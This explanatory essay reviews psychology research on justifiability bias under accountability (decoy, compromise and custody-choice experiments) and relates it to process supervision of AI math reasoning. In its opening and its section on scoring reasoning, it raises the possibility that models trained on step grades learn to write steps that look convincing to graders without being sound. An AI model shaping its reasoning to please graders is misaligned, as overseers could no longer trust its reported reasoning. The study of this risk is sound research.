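# Justifiability bias under accountability, and AI reasoning shaped to please graders

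## What accountability and step-by-step grading mean

Justifiability bias is the tendency to prefer what is easy to defend over what is best supported. Psychologists and consumer researchers have looked for it since the 1980s in people who expect to explain their judgments to someone else. A similar worry now applies to AI language models, because developers train some of them by scoring their written reasoning as well as their answers.

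A manager in a German public administration was fairly confident that an external applicant with better qualifications would do a job better than an internal one, but offered the post to the internal applicant under pressure from superiors. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in their survey *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), call this a defensive decision: the decision maker believes one option is best for the organisation but chooses the second-best for self-protection. An anecdote on the blog Farnam Street involves less pressure from above. Personal assistants in London almost always booked their bosses' flights to New York from Heathrow, although London City airport was nearer and easier to reach. The boss would blame the airline for a late flight from Heathrow, but would blame the assistant for a late flight from London City because the assistant had picked the unusual airport.

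Justifiability bias includes cases where people knowingly choose the option that is easier to justify, as the hiring manager did despite knowing which candidate was better. It also includes cases where people mistake the resulting preference for an honest one. The assistants, for example, may never have compared the airports.

The AI case comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had a language model write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, one step per line, and paid people to grade each step. A step got a positive mark if it was correct and reasonable, a negative one if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral one if it was ambiguous, for instance valid but subtly misleading. The researchers collected about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions and trained a second model to predict the mark a step would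 get.

In both the office and AI training, someone other than the reasoner judges the reasoning. Answering to a boss can lead people to favor choices that are easy to explain. The question is whether scoring a model's written steps similarly favors steps that look right to the grader over steps that are right.

### Accountability

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain or justify one's judgments or choices to others. The expectation matters more than the explanation itself, because the judgment is made before it is explained. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter written for the US intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) treat accountability as a question of who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences. An analyst's superior may have well-known opinions or keep them private, and may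 or may not tolerate dissent. Any of these conditions can change what the analyst is willing to say or how the analyst thinks, and an observer can't easily tell which has changed.

Experimenters usually study accountability by comparing two sets of instructions. Before students saw any evidence, Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, assured one group that their answers would be completely confidential and that even the experimenter would not know who had written what. They told the other group that researchers would interview them about how they had used the information, and had them sign a form allowing a tape recording. A companion study by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, made the confidential condition stricter. Those students picked a five-digit code instead of giving their names and were told that the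 data would go to researchers at another institution. The accountable students expected to "explain and justify" their opinions to another participant, on tape.

In a consumer research study, *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) asked marketing students to choose among products. Some printed their names on the questionnaire and initialled every page of choices. They were led to expect that the class would evaluate everyone's choices, listed by surname in a booklet, and that they might have to defend their own. The other students left their names off and were promised total confidentiality.

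Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but the accountable students both have to give reasons and lose their anonymity, so either could cause a difference between the groups. The confidential group also has some accountability because, as Simonson points out, people absorb the standards of those who usually judge them and apply those standards in private. The experiments therefore compare more accountability with less. Small changes of wording may matter too. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) contrast asking people to explain how they reached their conclusions with telling them that they will be required to. They also contrast asking people to defend a view with asking them to help the listener understand it.

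### Process and outcome

People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision or for how it turned out. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes the pure forms as process accountability, where people expect to justify their efforts and strategies, and outcome accountability, where they expect to answer only for results. Hybrid schemes combine both.

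Chang and colleagues asked volunteer forecasters questions such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. Under outcome accountability, forecasters answer for how close their stated probabilities came to what happened. Under process accountability, they answer for whether they followed guidelines for good forecasting, such as looking for a class of comparable past events and asking how often they occurred. These guidelines can be tight enough to specify every move, or so loose that people have to guess what their judges would count as good thinking. Patil and colleagues complain that laboratory versions of process accountability are mostly loose, whereas real organisations tend to have settled ideas about proper procedure. Someone who doesn't know what the evaluator wants has reason to think broadly, while an employee who does know can simply supply it.

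Intelligence agencies have argued for years over whether to judge analysts by their process or their results. Tetlock and Mellers report the case for process: analysts cannot control world events, so judging them by results rewards luck and punishes careful work. Opponents fear that analysts judged on process will spend their effort persuading superiors that they are rigorous, which is essentially a concern about justifiability bias. But outcome measures can go wrong too. At the food company H. J. Heinz, division managers' bonuses depended on earnings rising over the previous year. Managers produced the required growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services, which harmed the company as a whole.

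### How a model's reasoning gets a score

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. The software then draws one using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Because each draw involves chance, the same problem can yield different traces, some better than others, and training can exploit that variation.

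In reinforcement learning, a model writes many traces, something scores them, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that traces like the high-scoring ones become more probable. A grader is any person or model whose scores train another model or select among its outputs. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used a version of this method with two forms. In the outcome-based form, the model wrote 96 complete traces for a problem, the researchers kept those that ended in the right number, and the model trained on them. In the step-based form, the model wrote 96 candidates for the next step only. A reward model, which is trained to give scores, picked the best candidate, and the trace continued from there until it reached an answer or a limit of 15 steps. The model then trained on the assembled traces, and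 the cycle repeated.

If a way of writing tends to score well, the model will write that way more often, whatever the reason for the score, and fear of blame plays no part in this.

Step-level supervision, or process supervision, is training that scores the steps of a trace, not only the final answer. A process reward model learns to give those scores from people's marks, as in the OpenAI work, or from automatic checks. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two uses for it. While a model is answering, the reward model can rank several attempts or steer the search for a good one. During reinforcement learning, its scores serve as rewards, so the model gets feedback throughout a trace instead of only at the end. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only for ranking and did not train the solution-writing model on them, so their study measures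 how well a grader selects solutions but cannot show what a model would learn from the grader's scores.

One of their problems shows how the two kinds of scoring differ. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14, since 14/35 is 2/5. Below is an invented example of a trace a model might write, labeled under the two schemes used by Uesato and colleagues. In the first scheme, every step gets the same label as the final answer. In the second, a step is labeled correct only if everything up to that point is correct.

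| Step in the trace | Scored by final answer | Scored by step |
|---|---|---|
| Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7 | correct | correct |
| x / (3x − 7) = 2/5 | correct | correct |
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | correct | correct |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | correct | incorrect |
| x = 7 | correct | incorrect |
| 3 × 7 − 7 = 14, so the answer is 14 | correct | incorrect |

The fourth line should double the 7 but doesn't. The last line then gives the denominator as the numerator, and the two errors happen to produce the correct answer, 14. Training on final answers would make this trace more likely. Step-level supervision would catch the first error at the fourth line. The fifth line follows from the fourth but also fails, because it rests on that error. If a trace correctly reaches 5x = 6x − 14 but then gives x = 12, scoring by final answer marks the whole trace wrong, while scoring by step marks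 only the last line wrong.

So on a problem like this one, step-level supervision is clearly the better guide to whether the reasoning supports its conclusion. But a step label records a grader's judgement of the step. Lightman and colleagues count it as an advantage of process supervision that it rewards a "human-endorsed chain-of-thought", but the value of that endorsement depends on how well the human judges. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the reference solutions to primary-school problems and still threw out about a fifth of the labels, because some annotators agreed too little with the others and some problems were ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues use the term "convincing wrong-answer" for solutions that their best reward model rated highly but that ended in the wrong answer. They deliberately sent these to the human labellers as the most informative ones to label.

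The way step scores are combined also has some bearing on this. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution as the probability that every step is correct, computed by multiplying the probabilities for the separate steps. Six steps at 0.95 each give about 0.74. If the reward model gives one of them 0.5 instead, the product falls to about 0.39. The drop is the same whether that step is an error or a valid but unfamiliar move. The assistant thinking about London City airport is in roughly this position.

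### Two yardsticks for bias

Unlike a mathematics problem, a choice between two beers or a guess about a stranger has no answer key. The human studies therefore test for bias by checking whether judgments are consistent, mainly using two principles that don't require knowing the right answer.

The principle for choices is regularity, which Simonson takes from the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce: adding an item to a set cannot raise the probability of choosing an item that was already in it. In symbols, if a set A contains option x and a larger set B contains everything in A, then

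P(x chosen from B) ≤ P(x chosen from A).

One of Simonson's choice sets offers a six-pack of beer at $1.90 with a quality rating of 65 and another at $2.80 with a rating of 75. Suppose there is also a third at $3.10, rated 75. It costs more than the $2.80 beer and is no better, so nobody has a reason to buy it. A shopper with settled tastes who chooses the $2.80 beer from the three would also have chosen it from the first two. Adding the third beer could take buyers from the others, but it should not bring the $2.80 beer new ones. Experiments with such inferior options, called decoys, test whether adding one makes more people choose the option it is inferior to.

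The share can legitimately rise only if the shopper learns something from the extra option. A person who doesn't know what beer costs might conclude from the $3.10 price that $2.80 is reasonable. Simonson guarded against this by printing, next to each attribute, the range of values across all brands on the market, so people did not have to infer it from the options in front of them.

Under the principle of irrelevance, a fact with no bearing on an outcome should not change a prediction of it. Tetlock and Boettger had people predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read that he was cheerful, or that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. If these details are irrelevant, people who know how many hours Robert studies should predict the same average with or without them. Experiments on the dilution effect test whether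 people do so.

The conclusion depends on N being worthless, so Tetlock and Boettger counted a fact as irrelevant only if at least 80% of a separate group of students rated it useless for the prediction. Another group confirmed that the facts were still useless when read together. A further group confirmed that they did not suggest an average student, which would have made a more middling prediction reasonable. The facts were therefore irrelevant as judged by the participants' peers, not by measured correlations with grades. That is enough to show that people were inconsistent by standards they would probably accept, but it leaves open whether tennis players get slightly different marks.

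When a judgment breaches either principle, something other than the merits has influenced it. That influence may not be a wish to look justified, because people may also breach the principles when their choices are confidential. To isolate the effect of accountability, experimenters need to compare people given different instructions. If those who expect an interview or a class discussion depart further from the principles than those promised confidentiality, some of the departure comes from having to answer to others.

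## How a defensible reason differs from a sound one

People who don't know what they want often look for reasons and choose the option with the best ones, which psychologists call reason-based choice. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, proposed that people seek and construct reasons to resolve the conflict between options and to justify their choice to themselves and others. In the usual economic account, a person assigns each option a utility (a number for how much they value it) and chooses the option with the highest, and any reasons come afterwards. In the reason-based account, the person may have no settled utilities beforehand, and the search for reasons produces the preference.

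Simonson traces the idea to two earlier psychologists. In 1975, Paul Slovic studied people choosing between two options they valued equally, and argued that they tend to take the one that is better on the attribute they consider more important. Suppose someone values two flats equally, one closer to work and the other roomier, and cares more about the commute than about space. The extra room already makes up for the longer commute, so she has no overall reason to prefer either flat. According to Slovic, people in her position tend to pick the closer flat because "the commute matters most to me" is easy to say. Henry Montgomery suggested in 1983 that people feel ready to choose once they have found arguments strong enough for a decision, which need not be the best arguments available.

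When two options are equally good, choosing between them by the attribute that is easiest to justify does no harm. But Slovic worried that people who rely on that attribute and neglect the others will sometimes reject an option that is better overall.

### The custody problem

The best-known demonstration is a problem Eldar Shafir published in 1993. Participants imagined serving on a jury that had to give one parent sole custody of an only child after a messy divorce. Parent A had an average income, average health, average working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work, had minor health problems and led an extremely active social life. Some of the 170 participants chose which parent to award custody to, and the rest chose which parent to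 deny custody to.

| | Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|---|
| Award custody to | 36% | 64% |
| Deny custody to | 45% | 55% |
| Total | 81% | 119% |

With only two parents, denying custody to one means awarding it to the other, so if 64% would award it to Parent B, about 36% should deny it to Parent B. Instead, a majority chose Parent B both when asked which parent to award custody to and when asked which parent to deny it to.

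Shafir's explanation, which he called compatibility, was that people give more weight to strengths when choosing and more weight to weaknesses when rejecting. Parent B has clear strengths and clear weaknesses, while Parent A has few of either. Each reason is a good one, since a close relationship does count in a parent's favour and constant travel does count against. But a one-sided list of good reasons can support a verdict that the full list would not.

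Later studies have given the result little support. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, gave the problem to thousands of people in several countries and found a small difference in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an online record of attempts to repeat the study. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave all eight of Shafir's original problems to 1,026 people. In the custody problem, 54.3% awarded custody to Parent B and 47.5% denied it, for a total of 101.8%. Two of the eight problems produced results similar to those from 1993, two produced the opposite pattern, and four showed no clear effect.

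Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, attributed the failed replication to the passage of time. They had people rate each trait separately, from −5 (highly negative) to 5 (highly positive). "Average working hours", which people had seen as neutral in the original pilot tests, now scored about 2, giving Parent A a point in their favor. They then wrote two versions with updated traits. In the first, 71% awarded custody to the parent with mixed traits and 57% denied it, for a total of 128%. The total for the second was 119%. Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, stand by their count of two successes in eight. Shafir and Cheek registered their new tests in advance and both came out as predicted, which is stronger support than an explanation offered only after the fact. The effect looks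 real for this problem, provided the mixed traits give people real reasons both to award custody and to deny it.

A rival explanation, known as accentuation, gives justification a larger role. The psychologist Douglas Wedell argued in 1997 that people feel a greater need for justification when choosing than when rejecting, and so give more weight to the differences between the options. Attractive options then look even better to people who are choosing, and unattractive ones even worse. Compatibility predicts totals above 100% for the mixed option whether it is attractive or not, whereas accentuation predicts totals above 100% for attractive mixed options and below 100% for unattractive ones. Chandrashekar and colleagues found examples of both. A lottery that 85.2% chose and 33.4% rejected had a total of 118.6%, and an election candidate whom only 9.3% chose and 70.9% rejected had a total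 of 80.2%. A later commentary, *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, supports Wedell's account.

But accentuation only exaggerates a preference that people already have. It can't easily explain why 57% would deny custody to a parent whom 71% would award it to. Shafir and Cheek now think that both processes contribute, along with plain mistakes in answering. The experiments are evidence that available reasons influence choices, but they don't show what happens when someone has to give those reasons to a boss, because they vary the wording of a question and not the level of accountability.

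### The tasty loaf

Simonson concedes that explaining a choice by how easy it is to justify can be tautological, and gives the example of someone who buys a loaf of bread because it tastes good. An economist would say that a tasty loaf has a higher utility for the buyer, and a psychologist might say that it is easier to justify. The second explanation adds nothing, because whatever makes the bread worth buying also makes the purchase easy to justify. A theorist can also find a reason for almost any choice once it has been made.

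Simonson replies that reasons help explain choices only when they don't simply mirror utility. The clearest case is a reason that comes from comparing the available options. Placing a worse beer next to another as a decoy doesn't make the better beer cheaper or improve it, but it lets shoppers justify choosing that beer by saying it is better than the decoy. If this argument leads more people to buy the better beer, utility can't explain the increase.

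He says this requires a problem simple enough for a researcher to list every reason people might use, and choosers who have trouble deciding on the attributes alone. He also used the theory to predict in advance that an option would gain buyers by becoming the middle one of three, and his choice experiments supported the prediction. The updated custody problem avoids the circularity in another way, by having one group of people rate the traits before another group chose between the parents.

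I think these conditions are met less often than one would like.

Much of the evidence comes from choices between two or three products with two attributes each, because outside the laboratory nobody can list every reason a person might have.

### Justifiability and soundness

Justifiability is how easily someone can defend a choice or a step of reasoning to a given audience, so it can change with the audience. Soundness is whether the reasoning supports its conclusion, regardless of what any audience thinks. Logicians use "sound" more strictly, for a valid argument with true premises, but here it also covers reasoning from evidence that makes a conclusion probable.

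Kivetz (1999), in *Advances in Research on Mental Accounting and Reason-Based Choice*, describes a study in which wine collectors considered drinking a bottle that they had bought years earlier for $20 and could now sell at auction for $75. More than half felt that drinking it would cost them nothing, or would even save them money. A collector can defend this by saying that he paid for the bottle long ago, so the money is gone either way. His friends at dinner will probably accept this argument, which even sounds like economics. An economist would object that drinking the bottle means giving up $75, and the argument has that flaw even if nobody at the table notices it.

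So the collector's argument is defensible, at least to his friends, but unsound. A reason can also be sound but harder to defend. Kivetz reports experiments that offered people either cash or a luxury, such as a cruise, worth the same amount or less. Taking the cruise looks like a mistake, because the cash could buy the cruise or something else. Some people took the luxury anyway, explaining that they would spend the cash on bills and never get the holiday. That reasoning is sound for someone who knows this about themselves and wants the holiday, but they would have to explain it to a listener who compares only the prices.

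A reason can be both sound and easy to defend, as when someone buys a $2.80 beer instead of a $3.10 beer of the same quality because it is cheaper. It can also be neither, as when someone buys the $3.10 beer because 310 is the number of their bus.

Justifiability bias can therefore do damage by leading people to accept bad arguments like the wine collector's or to avoid good choices like the cruise. The second is harder to spot because a good argument that someone keeps quiet about leaves no record for others to examine.

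### Different audiences, and what they do

People also justify choices to themselves, and Simonson lists several motives for doing so, including self-esteem, fear of later regret and the wish to see oneself as someone who has reasons. Justifying a choice to others is harder in one respect, because people usually know less about other people's preferences than about their own. "I care more about quality than price" may satisfy the shopper but not a spouse who cares about price. Someone who doesn't know the listener's tastes therefore has an incentive to look for a reason that holds regardless of them, such as that one beer is cheaper than another and just as good.

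People can choose differently when they justify a choice to themselves than when they justify it to others. Kivetz proposed, as a hypothesis for others to test, that reasons people give only to themselves favour necessities, since "I need a sofa" is reason enough. A chance to explain the choice aloud might make it easier to buy an extravagant water-bed. Experiments that prompt people to think about regret also suggest that people can demand better reasons of themselves than others demand of them.

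An option can be unlikely to attract criticism without being easy to justify. Simonson asked 100 psychology students to predict how a marketing class would receive particular choices. The students expected less criticism of an option when it was the middle one in the set, but they did not expect it to be any easier to justify. A middle option isn't the best at anything, so there is little to say for or against it. When asked directly, 65 of the students said they would be more likely to criticise someone who tends to avoid middle options, and 35 said someone who tends to choose them. Descriptions of the person who tends to choose them included "wishy washy" and "settling for mediocrity". These are guesses about criticism, and real classmates might have been kinder or harsher.

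Which of the two matters more depends on whether the chooser gets a chance to explain the decision. People often judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it, and then the safest choice is one that nobody will question. The assistants who booked flights from Heathrow didn't need to argue for it. An assistant who expects to explain the choice to a boss who will listen can more safely book London City.

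### When a preference for defensible reasons is no bias

A reason may persuade people because it is good. An engineer who picks a calculation method her colleagues can check is choosing what is easy to defend, and she loses nothing if the method is right. If people can tell good arguments from bad ones, trying to convince them is a fairly good way to reach the right answer.

Few audiences are that reliable. Suppose, as an invented example, that an audience accepts 90% of the sound arguments it hears and 30% of the unsound ones. If 50 out of 100 arguments are sound, the audience will accept 45 sound ones and 15 unsound ones. Three quarters of the accepted arguments are sound, compared with half of the original pool. Someone with no better way to judge would do well to prefer arguments that this audience would accept.

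Now suppose that only 10 of the 100 are sound. The same audience accepts 9 sound arguments and 27 unsound ones, so three quarters of what it accepts is unsound. Choosing an argument the audience accepts still helps a person who would otherwise pick at random, because it raises their chance of getting a sound one from 10% to 25%. But a person whose own judgement finds a sound argument 80% of the time would do worse by following the audience in either case.

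A researcher who wants to call the preference a bias needs a case where the defensible option and the better-supported option differ, and needs evidence from outside the audience of which is which. Consistency tests supply only part of this. The custody experiments show that the wording of the question changed people's verdicts, which a juror has no good reason to allow. They don't show which parent should have had the child.

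### Reasoning as a tool for argument

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people care about defensible reasons because the main function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments meant to persuade, not to improve one's own beliefs. People reasoning alone therefore tend to collect support for what they already think. When they expect to have to defend their choices, reasoning "favors decisions that are easy to justify but not necessarily better". In this theory, justifiability bias results from reasoning performing its normal function, not from a malfunction.

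The theory gives a more favourable account of listeners. If people believed every argument they heard, they would be better off not listening, so persuasion can only last among people who are reasonably good at rejecting bad arguments. According to Wilson Quarterly's (2011) summary of the theory, people tend to accept the conclusion that comes most easily when nobody challenges them, and it is often wrong, while in groups the better arguments win out over time. Expecting an interview or class discussion is a poor substitute for such a group, because the person has to choose before anyone can respond and must guess at the objections.

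Some critics of the theory accept that reasoning may have evolved for argument but reply that people now also use it to reflect and to think through the consequences of important decisions. If they are right, knowing why reasoning evolved would tell us little about what a person is doing when she compares two flats on her own. The narrower claim that people favour easily justified options doesn't depend on the evolutionary account and has to be tested by experiments on choice.

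Other critics object to the evidence that people are good at evaluating arguments. Some experiments test whether people notice flaws in an argument's content, such as a false premise, and others test whether they notice flaws in its structure, where the conclusion doesn't follow. People who are good at one may not be good at the other. The wine collector's premises are true, because he did pay long ago and can't get that $20 back. His friends could check both facts and still miss that the bottle is worth $75.

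## Decoy and compromise options when people must justify a choice

In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that adding a clearly worse option to a pair can make more people choose the option it resembles. This is the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect or the asymmetric dominance effect. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. In Simonson's beer problem, the $2.80 six-pack dominates the $3.10 one. The $1.90 six-pack doesn't, because although it is cheaper, its quality is lower. The $3.10 beer is therefore a decoy, and the $2.80 beer is its target. Simonson also created a decoy for the $1.90 beer, priced at $2.20 with the same quality rating, 65.

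A student who picks the $2.80 beer over the $1.90 one can say that ten points of quality are worth 90 cents, but a classmate who is short of money may disagree. With the $3.10 decoy available, she can also argue that her beer is a better choice than the decoy, which holds whatever her classmates' tastes. But that argument gives her no reason to prefer her beer to the $1.90 one, which was her real alternative.

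Simonson suggests that people who may not get to explain a choice try to guess what their judges will notice, and it is easy to notice that one beer is clearly better than another. He expected the decoy effect in private choices too, because people can use the same comparison to break a tie in their own minds. But he predicted a larger effect among people who face an audience whose tastes they don't know. Someone buying beer for a spouse who always wants the cheap one doesn't need the comparison to justify the choice.

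### Beer and cars

Simonson's main experiment had 372 marketing students at three American universities. Some were accountable to their class, and the others were promised confidentiality. Each student saw one version of each problem: the original pair, the pair with a decoy for one option, or the pair with a decoy for the other. Simonson tested the decoy effect with the beers and with two cars, one with a smooth ride that did 24 miles to the gallon and a rougher one that did 33.

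| Option | Students | Share in the original pair | Share with its own decoy | Share with its rival's decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 beer | Confidential | 36% | 42% | 26% |
| $1.90 beer | Accountable | 27% | 44% | 11% |
| $2.80 beer | Confidential | 64% | 67% | 57% |
| $2.80 beer | Accountable | 73% | 87% | 53% |
| Smoother car | Confidential | 33% | 59% | 29% |
| Smoother car | Accountable | 44% | 65% | 17% |
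| Thriftier car | Confidential | 67% | 69% | 31% |
| Thriftier car | Accountable | 56% | 83% | 34% |

Every option did better with its own decoy than in the original pair, which violates regularity. Simonson measured the decoy effect by subtracting the last column from the one before it. The effect averaged about 24 points among the confidential students and 41 among the accountable ones, so accountability added about 17 points.

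This measure is generous because it counts both what an option gains from its own decoy and what it loses to its rival's. Losing buyers when another option is added doesn't breach regularity. Castillo later pointed out that researchers had been using one name for two effects, only one of which breaches regularity. If we count only the gain over the original pair, the average is about 9 points when choices were confidential and 20 under accountability. By this count, accountability adds about 10 points on average but nothing for the smoother car (21 points against 26).

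Simonson also fitted a statistical model that allows for each student's tastes. The model gives every option a score V and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(option i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ), where V = 0.82 U + 1.17 D + 0.44 (D × A).

U is an estimate of how much the student values the option, based on their earlier ratings of how important each attribute was. D is 1 if the option dominates a decoy and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the student is accountable. If a student values two options equally and only one dominates a decoy, the odds of choosing that one are exp(1.17), or about 3.2 to 1, when the choice is confidential. When the student is accountable, the odds rise to exp(1.17 + 0.44), or about 5 to 1.

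The decoy effect is clear here, since the estimate of 1.17 is nine times its standard error. The extra effect of accountability is less certain, because its standard error of 0.19 gives a 95% range from about 0.07 to 0.81. Accountability might therefore raise the odds by as little as 7% or more than double them. The estimate of this extra effect also comes from only two products.

The accountable students also seem to have guessed at their classmates' tastes. Even without a decoy, 73% of them chose the better, $2.80 beer, compared with 64% of students whose choices were confidential. When a decoy favoured the $2.80 beer, its share was 20 points higher among accountable students than among confidential ones. When a decoy favoured the $1.90 beer, its share was only 2 points higher. Simonson attributes this to students expecting the class to judge them more favourably for choosing quality than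 for saving money. That would have weakened the argument the decoy gave them for the cheaper beer.

It took little pressure to produce these effects. The students later rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely they had thought it was that they would have to justify their choices. The accountable students averaged 4.2 and the others 2.2.

### The middle option

The compromise effect is people's tendency to choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one in the set. In Simonson's study, students chose between a $299 television with a picture quality of 80 and a $350 one with a quality of 85. Some also saw a $503 television rated 100, which put the $350 model in the middle. Others saw a $146 one rated 65, which put the $299 model in the middle. Neither added television is a decoy, because each is the best of its set of three on price or picture quality.

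The $299 television's share was 48% when it was in the middle and 23% when it wasn't. The $146 television should have reduced the $299 one's share more than the $350 one's, because a new product usually takes most of its buyers from the products most like it. Across eleven options in five product categories, being in the middle raised an option's share by 17.5 percentage points on average.

In the clearest case, students read about a calculator battery that lasted 16 hours but had a 6% chance of corroding, and learned that it was unavailable. It still made a 14-hour battery the middle one of the three they had read about, and that battery's share was 60%, compared with 34% when it was at the end of the range.

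In a pilot study with 147 students, the compromise effect was significantly larger among those who expected to justify their choices. In the main experiment, the difference was small, averaging 2.6 points. The model's coefficient for being the middle option was 0.63, and the additional coefficient for accountability was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.11.

Simonson suggests that the threat of a class discussion may have been less convincing at the two universities where he didn't work. Among students at his own university, accountability did significantly enlarge the compromise effect. But he looked at that subgroup after finding no significant effect overall, and the same threat was convincing enough to enlarge the decoy effect among the same 372 students.

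The psychology students' judgments suggest a better explanation. They expected a middle option to attract less criticism but to be no easier to justify, whereas they expected an option that dominated a decoy to be both less criticised and easier to justify. Simonson had each student judge the options with and without the extra item, so differences in quality between the products can't fully explain this result. Someone who chooses the dominating beer can answer an objection by pointing out that it is better than the decoy.

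### Changing one's mind aloud

The simplest explanation for why decoys work would be that people aren't paying attention. A student in a hurry sees that one beer is obviously better than another, ticks it and moves on. If so, accountability should make decoys less effective, since people who expect to explain their choices generally take more care.

Simonson asked 21 graduate students to think aloud while they chose, and the recordings suggest the opposite. Some students first said that one attribute mattered more and then chose accordingly, mostly quickly. The decoy seems to have mattered more for students who had no such rule. When they chose the dominating option, they tended to talk longer, call the decision difficult and discuss the option's drawbacks as well as its advantages. Only 39% of these choices agreed with the importance ratings the students had given beforehand, compared with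 more than 80% of the other choices.

One student choosing among three supermarkets had rated the importance of distance 10 out of 10 and variety 4 before the task. Supermarket A was the nearest and had the least variety. Supermarket C was farther away and had the most variety. Supermarket B was farther away than C and had less variety, so C dominated it. The student said that distance was very important and chose A, but then noticed that C had more items than B and was half a mile closer, and said, "so I will change my decision and choose C."

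C does have an advantage over B, but A was still the nearest shop, and distance mattered most to the student. Nobody would choose B, yet the student counted C's advantage over it as a point against A. The student had already reached a decision and then kept thinking, so this wasn't haste.

This example comes from one student, and Simonson didn't vary accountability in this study. Thinking aloud for a researcher may also make people look for things to say. Still, if decoys work on people who are deliberating, we can't rely on extra deliberation to prevent the effect. Simonson concludes that accountable people's more complex thinking doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

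### Choosing someone for a job

Hiring has higher stakes than choosing a beer and is closer to the decisions people have to explain. Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006), in *Context effects on group-based employee selection decisions*, had individuals and groups choose a salesperson for a retail company. Participants learned that the case was real and that the researchers knew how each applicant had later performed, so there was a right answer.

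In the experiment, the decoy effect appeared in both individuals and groups, but only when people knew they would have to justify how they had reached the decision. Outcome accountability alone did not produce it. This is a stronger result than Simonson's, in which students whose choices were confidential also responded to decoys, though less than accountable students did.

Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, tried to repeat the earlier finding with 242 business students. Half chose a plant manager for a company and half chose a job for themselves. Candidate A had an interview rating of 5 out of 9 and a work sample rating of 80 out of 100, and candidate B had 7 and 66. Everyone also saw a decoy, either a weaker version of A (4 and 80) or a weaker version of B (7 and 54). The job options used the same numbers to rate flexible hours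 and location.

One group simply chose. A second read that they would write an essay explaining their decision, that a graduate student would evaluate it, and that researchers would interview some of them. A third read that they might later regret their choice and wish they had picked another option.

| | Controls | Accountable | Reminded of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the target | 68% | 76% | 41% |
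| Said they had expected to explain the choice | 20% | 49% | 24% |
| Wrote that the decoy was worse than the target | 15% | 38% | 14% |

Nobody in the experiment chose between A and B without a decoy, but adding the shares that chose each target can still reveal a decoy effect. Among the controls, 87.5% chose option A when it was the target and 50% chose option B when it was the target, a total of 137.5%. In a choice between A and B alone, the two shares would add up to 100%, so at least one option must have gained from its decoy. The total was 152.5% for the accountable students and about 83% for those reminded of regret.

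Accountability therefore did not reduce the decoy effect, but the rise in the target's share from 68% to 76% was not statistically significant. With about 80 students in each group, the 95% range for the difference runs from a drop of about 6 points to a rise of about 22, so the result is compatible with an increase as large as Simonson's and also with no increase. All of the rise came from the hiring task, where the target's share went from 66% to 83%, while in the job task it stayed at 70%. This pattern would fit Slaughter and colleagues' result if hiring is what makes people worry about an audience, but the difference in the hiring task wasn't significant by itself either.

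The threat was also rather weak, since only half of the accountable students said they had expected to explain their choice. Of those 39 students, 37 chose the target. Connolly and colleagues are right to put this apparently strong support in a footnote, because students were randomly assigned to receive the accountability instructions but not to believe them. Those who believed them may have differed from the rest in other ways, and they reported their expectations after choosing.

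### Regret

The reminder of regret produced the largest change. Connolly and colleagues had found the same effect in a smaller experiment with 62 students, where 87% of the controls chose the target, compared with 62% of those who had read about regret.

They attribute this to the audience the students had in mind. Students reminded of regret reported thinking more about justifying the choice to themselves, while accountable students reported thinking more about justifying it to someone else. A graduate student marking essays may accept "I picked a winner" as a reason, but a person who imagines being stuck in the wrong job is more likely to see that the decoy was easy to beat.

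If this is right, a purely numerical explanation of the decoy effect is incomplete. Some psychologists think decoys change how large the differences between options look, so that a candidate with an interview rating of 4, for instance, makes a 5 look less bad. All three groups saw the same numbers, so this can't by itself explain why the effect was present in two groups and absent in the third.

However, the reminder may simply have turned students away from whichever option they were leaning towards, because it asked them to imagine wishing they had picked another one. For most students, the option they were leaning towards would be the target. Better scrutiny alone should have returned the target's share to one half, but the share fell slightly below that, although the difference was not statistically significant.

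### What people wrote afterwards

After choosing, all the students described how they had decided. Of the 53 who noted that the decoy was worse than the target, 52 had chosen the target. Of the 189 who didn't mention this, 98 (52%) had chosen the target, about what one would expect without a decoy. Accountable students mentioned that the decoy was worse more than twice as often as the others.

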